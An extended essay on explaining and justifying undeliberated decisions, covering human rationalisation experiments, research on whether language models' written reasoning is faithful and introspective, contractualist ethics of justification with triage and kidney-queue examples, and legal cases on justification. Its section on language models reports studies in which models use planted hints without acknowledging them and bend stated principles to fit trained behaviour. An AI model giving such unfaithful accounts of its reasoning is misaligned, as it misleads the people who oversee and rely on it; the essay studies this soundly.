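Experiments on blind choice raise a similar worry. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose at random, without knowing it, between faces they had liked equally. They then liked the chosen faces more, even though they learned that their choices had been random before they rated the faces again. A random choice contains no hidden wisdom that a rationalisation could extract. The evidence is mixed. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no significant change after blind choices between landscapes, and notes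 that the effect is small. But if people do rationalise random acts as readily as well-practised ones, a rationalisation is at best a hypothesis. The nurse's belief that grey-faced people are in danger still needs checking against what happened to those people.

### What language models leave out

A language model will also explain itself on request, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour. They often test this much as Nisbett and Wilson did, by adding an influence that nobody would offer as a good reason. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

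Chen and colleagues applied the method to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted a hint about the answer in the question. If a model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is added, the hint must have made the difference, so a faithful account would mention it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models in such tests used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

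A model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning without lying about it. Every step it writes might be true and still mislead a reader who assumes that those steps settled the answer. Models can also use written reasoning to justify a conclusion that training has already fixed. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded models for certain behaviour and later gave them written principles that conflicted with it. They found that the models' reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the behaviour.

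These tests are becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints reveal unfaithfulness only in models that are misled by them, and that newer models are misled less and less often. A model that ignored every hint would pass, however badly it explained its other answers.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. One of their tasks works as follows:

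1. A model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second description from the same medical data that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. Another model predicts how the first will answer the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

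They score explanations by how much of the possible improvement they deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation scores 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Useless explanations score 0, and misleading ones score less than 0.

The researchers tested 18 models, since superseded, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

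One dilemma shows how an explanation can fail. A car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the second case wrong. For most of the larger models, the figure was about 6% to 8%.

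An explanation could help a predictor by pointing out what a sensible person would consider, even if it contained no self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
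|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the models' own explanations were better in every family. That is evidence of some self-knowledge, and the advantage can't all come from reading back hidden reasoning, because the Gemma models don't produce any. But the table also shows that explanations from a model with no inside information gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found with the students who had never read about the messy crib. Most of the explanations' usefulness comes from general knowledge about which facts bear on a question, and only a small part comes from the model's knowledge of itself.

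### Whether models have privileged access

Researchers say that a model has privileged access if it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same information could not. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer.

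*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counted an accurate self-report as introspection if the state it described had helped to cause the report. One of its examples was a model that correctly estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. In response, Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

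The result undermines that example but has little bearing on the triage model. Temperature is applied only after the network's calculation, so there may be nothing inside the network to report. The woman wants to know about a consideration that shaped the calculation itself.

On questions of that kind, the evidence is more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what happens inside them. For example, they asked what kind of text activates a given feature, and a correct answer might be "city names". They used existing interpretability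 methods to obtain the correct answers.

After this training, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own features. An unrelated model of similar size scored 70 at describing the same features, and a related model nearly nine times as large scored 74 at best. But two close relatives of the small model scored 77. Being built like the small model apparently helped, even if the model giving the description was a different one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models also largely explained an apparent advantage in reporting on their own knowledge of language. Similarly, a nurse who trained at the same school might understand this nurse's choices better than a stranger would, without any access to her mind.

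Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the explanations it learns may be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by asking models whether their answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. They trained each model on correct answers about its earlier behaviour and tried to keep that behaviour from changing, but it still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time in the hint test, 82% in a test of whether models flatter people who describe their own conduct, and 63% in a test of when they refuse requests.

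So the models had not just memorised the explanations they were taught. In the test with hints, the researchers altered a model's activations and found that changes that shifted its answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model explained its answer partly by reusing the calculation that produced it. The effect disappeared in models whose behaviour the researchers had let drift freely.

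Sceptics such as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a higher standard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its internal states as internal states, not merely to be affected by them. They re-examined a test from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers add a concept's pattern to a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues tried a similar test on four other models. In some trials they suggested the concept only through the text, yet the models often still said that someone had altered their activations. The models seemed to detect something odd without being able to identify its source.

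*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something has happened to them but cannot identify what. In contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal states changes its reports even when the visible text stays the same, and finds signs that the model processes information about those states before it answers.

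The woman doesn't need this dispute to be settled. If a triage model told her that grey skin had made the difference, she would want to know whether that was true, and a model could answer correctly without representing its own states as such. An explanation that reuses the calculation behind the ranking would be good enough for her, provided the hospital had tested such explanations on other patients.

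### Testing each kind of account

Saying that something caused a behaviour implies that the behaviour would have been different without it. The hospital can therefore test the nurse's report with actors or old records, and the model's by editing the notes. The hospital should also ask someone else to guess the nurse's reason. If the guess is as accurate as her own answer, her answer may still be true, but it tells the hospital nothing an outsider couldn't.

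A reconstruction of good reasons is a claim about the two patients. To test it, the hospital has to check whether the man was grey and sweating, whether those signs suggest a heart attack, and whether that outweighs the woman's pain and her longer wait. What the nurse was thinking is irrelevant. The main danger is that someone who already knows which patient went first will look only for facts that support that choice. The hospital can guard against this by giving both sets of notes to another nurse who doesn't know.

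The third kind of account goes back to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment. Other people may then demand reasons and hold the speaker to whatever follows from the claim. Brandom's theory is about claims in general, but it applies naturally to reasons for acting. A nurse who says that grey skin justified sending the man first has committed herself to treating grey skin as important in similar cases, even when she dislikes the patient.

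As an alternative to Cushman's theory, Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalisation evolved largely because it makes people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. Someone who has adopted a reason for what they did is likely to act on it again. This helps to explain why people would want explanations of behaviour even when those explanations are inaccurate.

We can test a commitment only by what the person does afterwards. The hospital would look at whether the nurse's later choices fit what she said, and whether she treats a lapse as something she has to explain or correct. Frank, who agreed that fear was a bad reason for avoiding his check-up and still couldn't go, made a sincere commitment he was unable to keep. A nurse who learns that she has been favouring men who resemble a dead patient could say "from now on, what counts is how ill they look" and keep to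 it. Her statement would be a good commitment even though it would be false as a report of her past choices.

Language models do badly on this test. GPT-5.2 stated a principle about not taking active measures, then broke it when the men and women were swapped. It answered each question separately, so it couldn't refer back to the principle. Guo and colleagues' training doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a model's explanations fit its behaviour, and keeping a commitment requires the reverse. The hospital could take on the commitment itself by writing the principle into the triage model's instructions or training, testing whether the model's rankings follow it, and withdrawing the model if they don't.

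A false report can still contain a sound justification. Suppose the nurse really called the man because he looked like the patient who died. He was still grey and sweating, which can mean a heart attack, and a possible heart attack justified sending him first. Similarly, the language model's account of carrying the 1 was inaccurate, but it did prove that the sum was right.

But the false part matters when anyone relies on it. It can't show that the nurse was justified, because the good reason she gives did not guide her. It also misleads the woman about what the nurse will do next. If the woman's own skin turns grey while she waits, she will expect the nurse to call her at once, but the nurse may not, because the woman looks nothing like the man who died.

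## What is owed to the people affected

The nurse may be wrong about why she acted as she did and still be able to explain to the woman why the man should have gone first. Contractualists, who hold that acting rightly means acting in ways one can justify to others, have tried to say what such an explanation must include.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The best-known contractualist is the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, we compare the burdens that each possible principle would place on the people it affects.

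Two principles might govern the waiting room. Under "first come, first served", the man waits behind everyone who arrived earlier, and he may die. Under "most urgent first", the woman spends two more hours in pain. Each has a reason to object to one principle, but his is much weightier, so he can reasonably reject the first and she can't reasonably reject the second. This holds even if she is furious, because the test is what people could reasonably reject, not what they do reject.

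This comparison does not involve the nurse's thoughts. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argued that whether an act is permissible seldom depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. If the nurse sends the man through because he is a colleague's father, she still does what she ought to do. Her reason does affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, which includes what it shows about her attitude to the other patients, and the woman may blame her for that. But an undeliberated act can be permissible on the same grounds as a deliberated one, because those grounds are facts about the patients.

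Scanlon allowed two exceptions. Someone's reasons can help predict what they will do next, and sometimes the meaning of an act makes it wrong, as when an employer turns people away out of contempt for their race. The first matters a great deal for learned behaviour. The nurse who responds to a patient's resemblance to one who died, for example, may overlook the next ill person who lacks the resemblance.

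Contractualists can also ask which principles should govern how people choose. Patients could reasonably reject a principle that let nurses choose by coin toss when they had time to look at each patient. A nurse who tossed a coin and happened to send the man first would have picked the right patient but wronged everyone in the room by choosing that way.

The philosopher Rainer Forst asks for more than Scanlon does. In *The Right to Justification* (English translation 2012), he argues that nobody may subject a person to rules or treatment without reasons that meet two conditions, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity means that those giving the reasons claim nothing for themselves that they deny to others, and don't simply assume that others share their values. Generality means that everyone affected could share the reasons, so nobody's objections are ignored. Forst also thinks that the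 people affected must be able to demand the reasons and dispute them. A philosopher could apply Scanlon's test without speaking to the woman, but on Forst's view a hospital that had a perfect justification and withheld it from her would still wrong her.

Forst's right doesn't require the nurse to have deliberated either. Somebody else at the hospital can work out the reasons afterwards, as long as the woman hears them and can challenge them.

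### Tom's place in the queue

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, draw a bold conclusion about "black box" systems, whose workings even experts can't follow. They think that people can justify what such a system does without being able to explain it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To explain a decision, someone has to give the motivating reasons behind it.
2. Nobody can get these out of a large black box system, and the usual tools for explaining such systems supply something else.
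3. To justify a decision, someone has to give normative reasons for it.
4. Normative reasons don't depend on what happened inside whoever or whatever made the decision.
5. So people can justify a black box system's decisions without explaining them. If the system is also reliable, they can trust it.

The second step relies on a criticism of two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a much simpler model that also refuses him, using a weighted sum of factors such as income and debt, and presents the weights as the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a weighted sum can approximate the bank's model near one applicant but not everywhere.

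SHAP divides a prediction among the factors as friends might divide a taxi fare. In Babic and colleagues' example, Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Each person pays the average of what they add to the fare in the two orders, so Alice pays (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = $7.50 and Bob pays (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = $12.50. This is a sensible way to divide a prediction, but it doesn't describe the steps the model took to reach that prediction.

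The criticism is fair for SHAP but too hasty for LIME. A line that touches a curve has the same slope as the curve at that point. LIME's output may therefore correctly show that a slightly higher income would have got Steve the loan, even if the same advice would be wrong for Stacey. That fact would be an explanatory reason for the refusal whether or not the bank's model has motivating reasons.

Babic and colleagues support the rest of the argument with an analogy. An American appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. The analogy is imperfect because a network writes no opinion, so somebody who already knows its decision has to write one for it. Babic and colleagues also admit that a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribed judge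 might write an excellent opinion, but would have reached the same verdict if the facts had been different.

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who needs a kidney. Kidneys are scarce, and an automated system has placed him low in the queue. He demands to know why. They think he should be told how badly he needs a kidney compared with the other patients, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health each patient could expect from one. He might also ask whether the system followed rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as a ban on considering race.

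Babic and colleagues then describe a queue for kidneys that would be very hard to justify. It contains 50 Black patients aged 20 to 30, all in good health, and 50 White patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health. The system gives the White patients the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The queue is indefensible if we care most about how many healthy years each kidney will provide, but it might be defensible if we care most about who will die soonest without one, depending on what "poor health" means. So even with complete information about the patients, people may disagree about which normative reasons matter most. Babic and colleagues accept this and don't choose between moral theories.

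Someone might also defend the queue as the result of a fair lottery. Babic and colleagues think a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to distribute organs, but they use the idea to ask whether a fair process can justify an unequal result. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 100 billion billion billion draws, so the order is overwhelming evidence that there wasn't one. The lottery defence could justify Tom's place only if the system had actually held a fair lottery.

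Another of their examples raises the same difficulty. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients treatment four times as often as White patients. "Sickest first" still justifies this pattern if the White patients are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's tests are missing illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues rightly say that the answer depends on why the pattern occurs. But then the hospital can't fully justify its decisions until it has at least partly explained them.

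This weakens their argument but doesn't defeat it. They divide reasons into motivating and normative ones, which leaves out explanatory reasons that never motivated anybody, such as a faulty test. The hospital can discover the fault by retesting patients, without knowing what anyone was thinking or examining the inside of a network.

Babic and colleagues don't think every decision calls for a justification. A company that trades shares by computer needn't justify each trade. The claim to a justification is strongest when a decision distributes something scarce and important, such as medical care. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for one. Having to justify decisions restrains the powerful, because it gives critics something to examine. A justification can also show respect for the person who loses out. But Babic and colleagues warn that people can use one to soothe someone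 into accepting a bad decision.

### Consideration

Tom might have a complaint about how the system ranked him even if it ranked him correctly. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a judge who decides whether to grant bail by flipping a coin and freely admits it. The judge has still wronged the defendant by failing to show due consideration.

On this account, decision-makers show due consideration when their procedures respond appropriately to the claims people have on how others decide about them. Some of the duties this creates concern evidence. For example, a court that has an accurate program for estimating defendants' risk of reoffending should not use one that produces random scores. But accuracy isn't enough. Grant and colleagues describe a defendant whose long criminal record gives him a high risk score from a generally accurate program.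 His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that he is no longer dangerous now that it is gone. The program can't take this testimony into account, and a judge who followed the score anyway would treat him unfairly.

Decision-makers also have a duty to set some evidence aside. An employer shouldn't count race or sex against an applicant, even if it predicts something about future performance, and often shouldn't count close substitutes for them. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's soccer". A black box system can learn such a rule without its users noticing. The rule may also apply too rarely to affect overall figures. If a program treated everyone called Aloysius as dangerous, its accuracy would hardly change, but the people with that name would have a serious complaint.

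Grant and colleagues therefore think that decision-makers often have a strong, though not always decisive, reason to avoid black box systems. The argument applies only while a system's rules are unknown, so much of the objection disappears if researchers can discover them.

A further argument would apply even to a system with perfectly good and fully known rules. A court could choose a jury in the usual way, send everyone home, and run a computer model of each juror that reaches the verdict the juror would have reached, by the same rules. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong, even though the verdicts would be the same. Grant and colleagues suggest that the defendant was entitled to have fellow citizens think carefully about the case and take responsibility for the result.

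This argument also raises a problem for the nurse, who can take responsibility but gave the woman no careful thought. Writing about decisions to kill in war, Grant and colleagues say we normally owe people as much care as circumstances allow. In a busy emergency department, that may be only a practised glance. The hospital can then make up for it by thinking carefully about who does triage and how. People wait much longer for kidneys than for triage, so Tom has a stronger claim than the woman to have someone look at his case.

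### Rules that people can use

To dispute his place, Tom needs information he can act on. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases a moral right to explanation on this need. One of its examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them. They couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or what they should have done differently.

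They lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. People need it most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. Vredenburgh uses Scanlon's test to check that the right wouldn't be too burdensome. The right must be justifiable to everyone, including those who would have to provide the explanations.

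The people affected have a right to two kinds of rule-based explanation. One states the rule and the main reasons for having it, so that people can argue against the rule or show that someone has misapplied it. The other describes what generally causes the results that the rule rewards, so that people can plan. Neither has to include anybody's motivating reasons.

An Australian welfare program shows why it is often enough to know the rule. The program looked for people who had earned too much in some fortnight to qualify for the benefits they had received, but it averaged their yearly income across all fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of seasonal work and claimed benefits during the other 13, when they earned nothing, the program would treat them as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight and might send them a bill. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people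 could see the mistake and correct their own debts without knowing anything more about how the program had calculated them.

People may still need help to use what they learn. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no one like that to help them. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people should also have access to free expert help.

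The weak point of this proposal is that a simple rule may describe a complicated system badly. Vredenburgh accepts explanations that are only approximately true, because written rules don't fully describe how human organisations work either. But Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure that distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, if the people affected can't learn how to satisfy it.

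### Two systems that rank Tom 57th

We can test these views on an invented version of Tom's case in which he belongs in 57th place, because exactly 56 of the 100 patients need a kidney more than he does. One system ranks patients by need. Another ranks them by the length of their doctors' notes, because doctors wrote more about sicker patients in its training records. On this list, both systems happen to rank all 100 patients in the same order.

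The hospital can tell Tom that 56 people needed a kidney more than he did, whichever system it used. That is true and a good reason for his place in the queue, and he couldn't reasonably reject a principle that put them first. Babic and colleagues are right that this justifies his position. It would be absurd to move him up because the system reached the correct order by luck.

The difference appears as soon as anything changes:

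| What changes | System that ranks by need | System that ranks by length of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Tom gets much sicker, but nobody adds to his notes | He moves up | He stays 57th |
| Tom's health stays the same, but a new doctor writes much more about him | He stays 57th | He moves up |
| A healthier patient with longer notes joins the queue | Tom stays ahead | Tom falls behind |

Babic and colleagues could condemn the second system too, because they ask for reliability and allow that we can judge a process over time as well as a single result. But as with the triage model that favoured people who live alone, the hospital has to look at cases where the two measures disagree, such as very ill patients with short notes. This would show what the ranking depends on, which is a way of explaining it. So the hospital can justify relying on a system without understanding its inner workings, but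 it has to investigate what the system responds to.

Grant and colleagues can explain what is wrong with the second system even when it gets everything right. Nothing about Tom's health could have changed his place in the queue. The length of his notes might also be a proxy for something the hospital ought to ignore. If doctors write less about Black patients, the system will move those patients down the queue without receiving any information about race. Tom can therefore complain that the hospital used this system, though not that he was placed 57th. He would have no such complaint about the first system if the hospital had tested it thoroughly, even if nobody could follow its calculations.

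Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the hospital might tell Tom that it ranks patients by need because those who need kidneys most have the most to lose by waiting. This explanation would be true of the first system but not the second. A hospital using the second system could still give it in good faith, because the rule fits every place on the list. Tom would then wrongly expect to move up if he got worse. Vredenburgh describes a technique that checks a simple set of rules against the complicated system on new cases, but it would reveal the error here only if those cases included people whose notes didn't match their need.

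The hospital therefore owes Tom both the reasons that support his place and a correct account of what could change it. Without that account, he can't rely on the system to respond to him. But if the hospital gives him only the account, it might correctly tell him that his notes are too short, which doesn't justify denying anyone a kidney.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. On Taylor's account, we can at least partly explain a decision by identifying something that made a difference to it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused them a mortgage because their loan history was short. But the applicant may also want to know why loan history matters. It might indicate how responsibly people borrow, or it might only correlate with wealth, in which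 case using it would be much less fair.

Taylor thinks that to answer that, somebody has to give the reasons behind the decision. Asking an automated system for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company that uses the system has reasons, and the system might be said to have them by proxy, but companies often keep them secret. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or worsens racial injustice, that is enough to object to, even without proof of why it does so. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel.

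The mortgage question is easier to answer than Taylor allows. Without any explanation from the system, an analyst could check whether loan history still predicts repayment among people who are equally wealthy. If it doesn't, it was probably standing in for wealth.

Looking at outcomes is still valuable. Over several years it might expose the kidney system that relies on the length of patients' notes, but only after very sick people with short notes had died waiting. Auditors also have to know which patients to compare, and they would sort the deaths by length of notes only if they already suspected that it mattered. And Tom couldn't learn from good overall results what to do if his health got worse. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy, one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

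### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. John Zerilli and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they insist on transparent machines but trust opaque human experts. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs support the premise that people are often opaque, even to themselves. According to Taylor, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagreed in 2022, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than humans.

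Grant and colleagues accept that their argument counts somewhat against human judgement. If there is reason to suspect that a doctor is relying on a patient's race, there is reason not to leave the decision to that doctor. They don't conclude that people and black box systems are equally acceptable, because there is often a third choice, a simple statistical model with rules that anyone can read. Such models often predict about as well as complicated systems and, like the formulas that outdid clinicians, better than human experts. Babic and colleagues are less hopeful about this choice when the data are images or free text.

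Different demands can also be fair when the decision-makers differ. A court could demand full records from a computer model of a juror while letting human jurors talk in private, because secrecy may protect the humans from manipulation and the model doesn't need that protection.

The dispute is easier to resolve if we start from what the affected person needs, whoever or whatever decides, and ask what it takes to provide it. Tom needs to know that his health affects his place. A hospital can run a model on his record a thousand times in an evening, changing one detail each time, but it could not test a surgeon this way. It can therefore reasonably demand more tests of the model. Those tests are also more necessary if the same model ranks patients in fifty hospitals, since one bad rule would affect them all. A surgeon, on the other hand, may notice something odd about Tom's file and ring his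 doctor. But a hospital that tests its model every month and has never reviewed its surgeons' choices is applying a double standard, and Zerilli and colleagues would be right to object.

### Who must answer

When the nurse calls the man in, she can account for her own conduct. By Pollard's standard, she is responsible for what she could have noticed and stopped. But she didn't design her training, and if the hospital never told her what became of her patients, it must answer for the mistakes that this feedback would have corrected.

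The people who trained the triage model and the kidney system, and the people who use them, have to answer for them. Grant and colleagues imagine an employer who sets pay rises with a program written by a former employee. Unknown to the employer, the program gives extra points to men. An employer who has a duty not to base pay on sex also has a duty not to use this program. Handing a decision to someone else's procedure doesn't remove the duty, though the employer may be less to blame because they didn't know about the extra points.

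Tom's hospital is in a similar position. It chose to let the system rank its patients, so it owes him an answer. The developers chose the training records and are best placed to know what the system might have picked up from them, so they owe the hospital the information it needs to answer him. If they knew about the notes and didn't tell the hospital, most of the blame is theirs, but the hospital still can't leave Tom to get his answer from them. Babic and colleagues rightly say that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are blameworthy, but this doesn't settle how to divide the blame among several of them.

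Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave "responsibility gaps" when they killed the wrong people, because neither the weapon nor any person could properly be held responsible. Grant and colleagues reply that the main wrong is delegating such a decision at all. Their reply also helps with less deadly systems. Even if nobody at the hospital could have predicted that the system would go by the length of notes, somebody decided to rely on it and can explain why that seemed reasonable and what will change.

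Delegation isn't always an evasion. A government may have good public reasons for letting a science agency decide which research to fund, even if the agency's scientists choose on grounds that the government couldn't use. The hospital likewise needs reasons for delegating, and it should keep some control. Having a doctor approve the queue achieves little if the doctor approves whatever appears on the screen. A doctor who reads Tom's file and is willing to overrule the system can give him the consideration he is owed.

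### Justifications that people accept

Tom will probably take the answer better if it includes moral reasons. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on how people respond when a robot has to break one norm to follow another. An explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also gives the norms or values the act upheld. In Tom's case, "your test results put you 57th" would be only an explanation, and "56 people needed a kidney more than you did" would be a justification.

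Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even when participants disagreed with the robot's choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act while valuing its general ability to make decisions they can trust.

Moral language doesn't always have this effect. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour in different ways, for example as good, logical or normal. The type of explanation made little difference to how moral or trustworthy people thought the robot was. The two sets of results needn't conflict, since a robot can call an act good without saying which value it served and why that value mattered more than another.

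These experiments measured people's opinions of a robot, which can be better than the robot deserves. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that if a robot can't do a task but is good at repairing trust, people are likely to trust it when they shouldn't. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, some participants came up with their own justifications for a robot's deceptions. They did so least often when the robot was hiding something about itself, and in those cases they were also the most likely to say that someone besides the robot was involved.

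Tom's two systems show why acceptance is such poor evidence. The hospital can say "56 people needed a kidney more than you did" whichever system it used. He would presumably find this equally reassuring in either case, so his reaction can't show whether the system will respond when he gets worse. An experiment could test this directly by giving participants the same justification for two robots, only one of which goes on to act by the value cited, and then letting them watch both. If trust fell in the robot that didn't act by that value, people would be treating the justification as a commitment. If it didn't fall, the words alone would be sustaining their trust.

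Rejecting a justification doesn't show that it is unsound either. Tom may reject a fair place in the queue because he is frightened of dying. The hospital should still listen to his objection, because he may know something that it doesn't. He might say that he has been far sicker since the spring, and that nobody has written anything in his notes since his doctor retired in March.

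## How the law treats acts whose reasons were never formulated

If Tom or the woman in the waiting room sued the hospital, what the hospital had to show would depend on the legal rule they relied on, so the same undeliberated decision may pass one test and fail another. Under some rules, it is enough that good reasons supported an act, even if nobody thought of them. Under others, what counts is the reasons that actually produced the act. Under a third kind, a decision-maker can rely only on reasons given at the time.

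### The constable who didn't know

PFOA's *Top Cover Issue 8*, a magazine for police firearms officers, describes how in 1850 a parish constable named George Dadson was watching a copse at Cranbrook in Kent because people had been stealing wood from it. William Walters came out carrying some. Dadson called to him to stop, but Walters ran. Dadson had no other way of catching him, so he shot him in the leg.

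In *R v Dadson*, a constable named Dadson shot Walters, who was escaping after stealing wood. A constable could lawfully shoot an escaping felon if there was no other way to arrest him, but stealing wood was a felony only for a thief who already had convictions for it. Walters had those convictions, though Dadson didn't know that. The trial judge told the jury that a felony Dadson was unaware of could not justify the shot, and the judges who reviewed the case upheld his conviction.

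The legal philosopher John Gardner defended this kind of result in *Justifications and Reasons* (1996). People need a justification only for doing something they had reason not to do, such as shooting a man. On Gardner's view, they have one if an undefeated reason supported the act and they acted for that reason. Walters's record may have supplied such a reason, but Dadson didn't act on it, like the host who poisons a guest without knowing that the guest is plotting murder.

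Paul Robinson, an American criminal lawyer, argued in *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996) that whether an act is justified depends on the deed alone. Rules of justification tell everyone what they may do in given circumstances. If a constable who knew about Walters's record could lawfully have fired, then the rules allowed Dadson's shot, and his ignorance didn't make it any more harmful. But Dadson did try to do something that was unlawful as far as he knew, so Robinson would convict him of an attempt at most.

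The two views also differ over people who help. Suppose a second constable, who knew about the record, had handed Dadson the gun. Robinson can say that the second constable helped with a lawful shot. Gardner has to say that the second constable was justified in helping with an act that Dadson was not justified in doing. That sounds odd but is coherent, since the two men had different reasons. Robinson's proposed verdict has the advantage of recording both that the shot was permissible and that Dadson did not know it was.

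Neither view requires deliberation. If Dadson had recognised Walters as an old offender and immediately fired for that reason, the shot would have been justified on Gardner's view as well as Robinson's. It is less clear how the judges would have treated a constable who, after years of practice, could pick out hardened thieves but couldn't explain how. He might have been responding to signs of Walters's record without knowing about it in any sense a court would accept.

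American courts have faced a similar problem in cases about police officers who stop people on suspicion. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court required officers to have specific facts they can put into words, not just a hunch. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), it let them use their experience to see significance in details that an untrained person would miss. The officer's actual motive usually doesn't matter, however. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court upheld a stop for a genuine traffic offence, although the people in the car argued that the officers had wanted to look for drugs.

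The officer must therefore have known facts at the time that were good reasons for the stop, but they need not be the officer's actual reasons. An officer who relies on a practised eye can meet this standard if he or she can later describe what was visible. The nurses who could detect infections in newborns would have failed it until researchers helped them list the signs.

### Habit and trained reflexes

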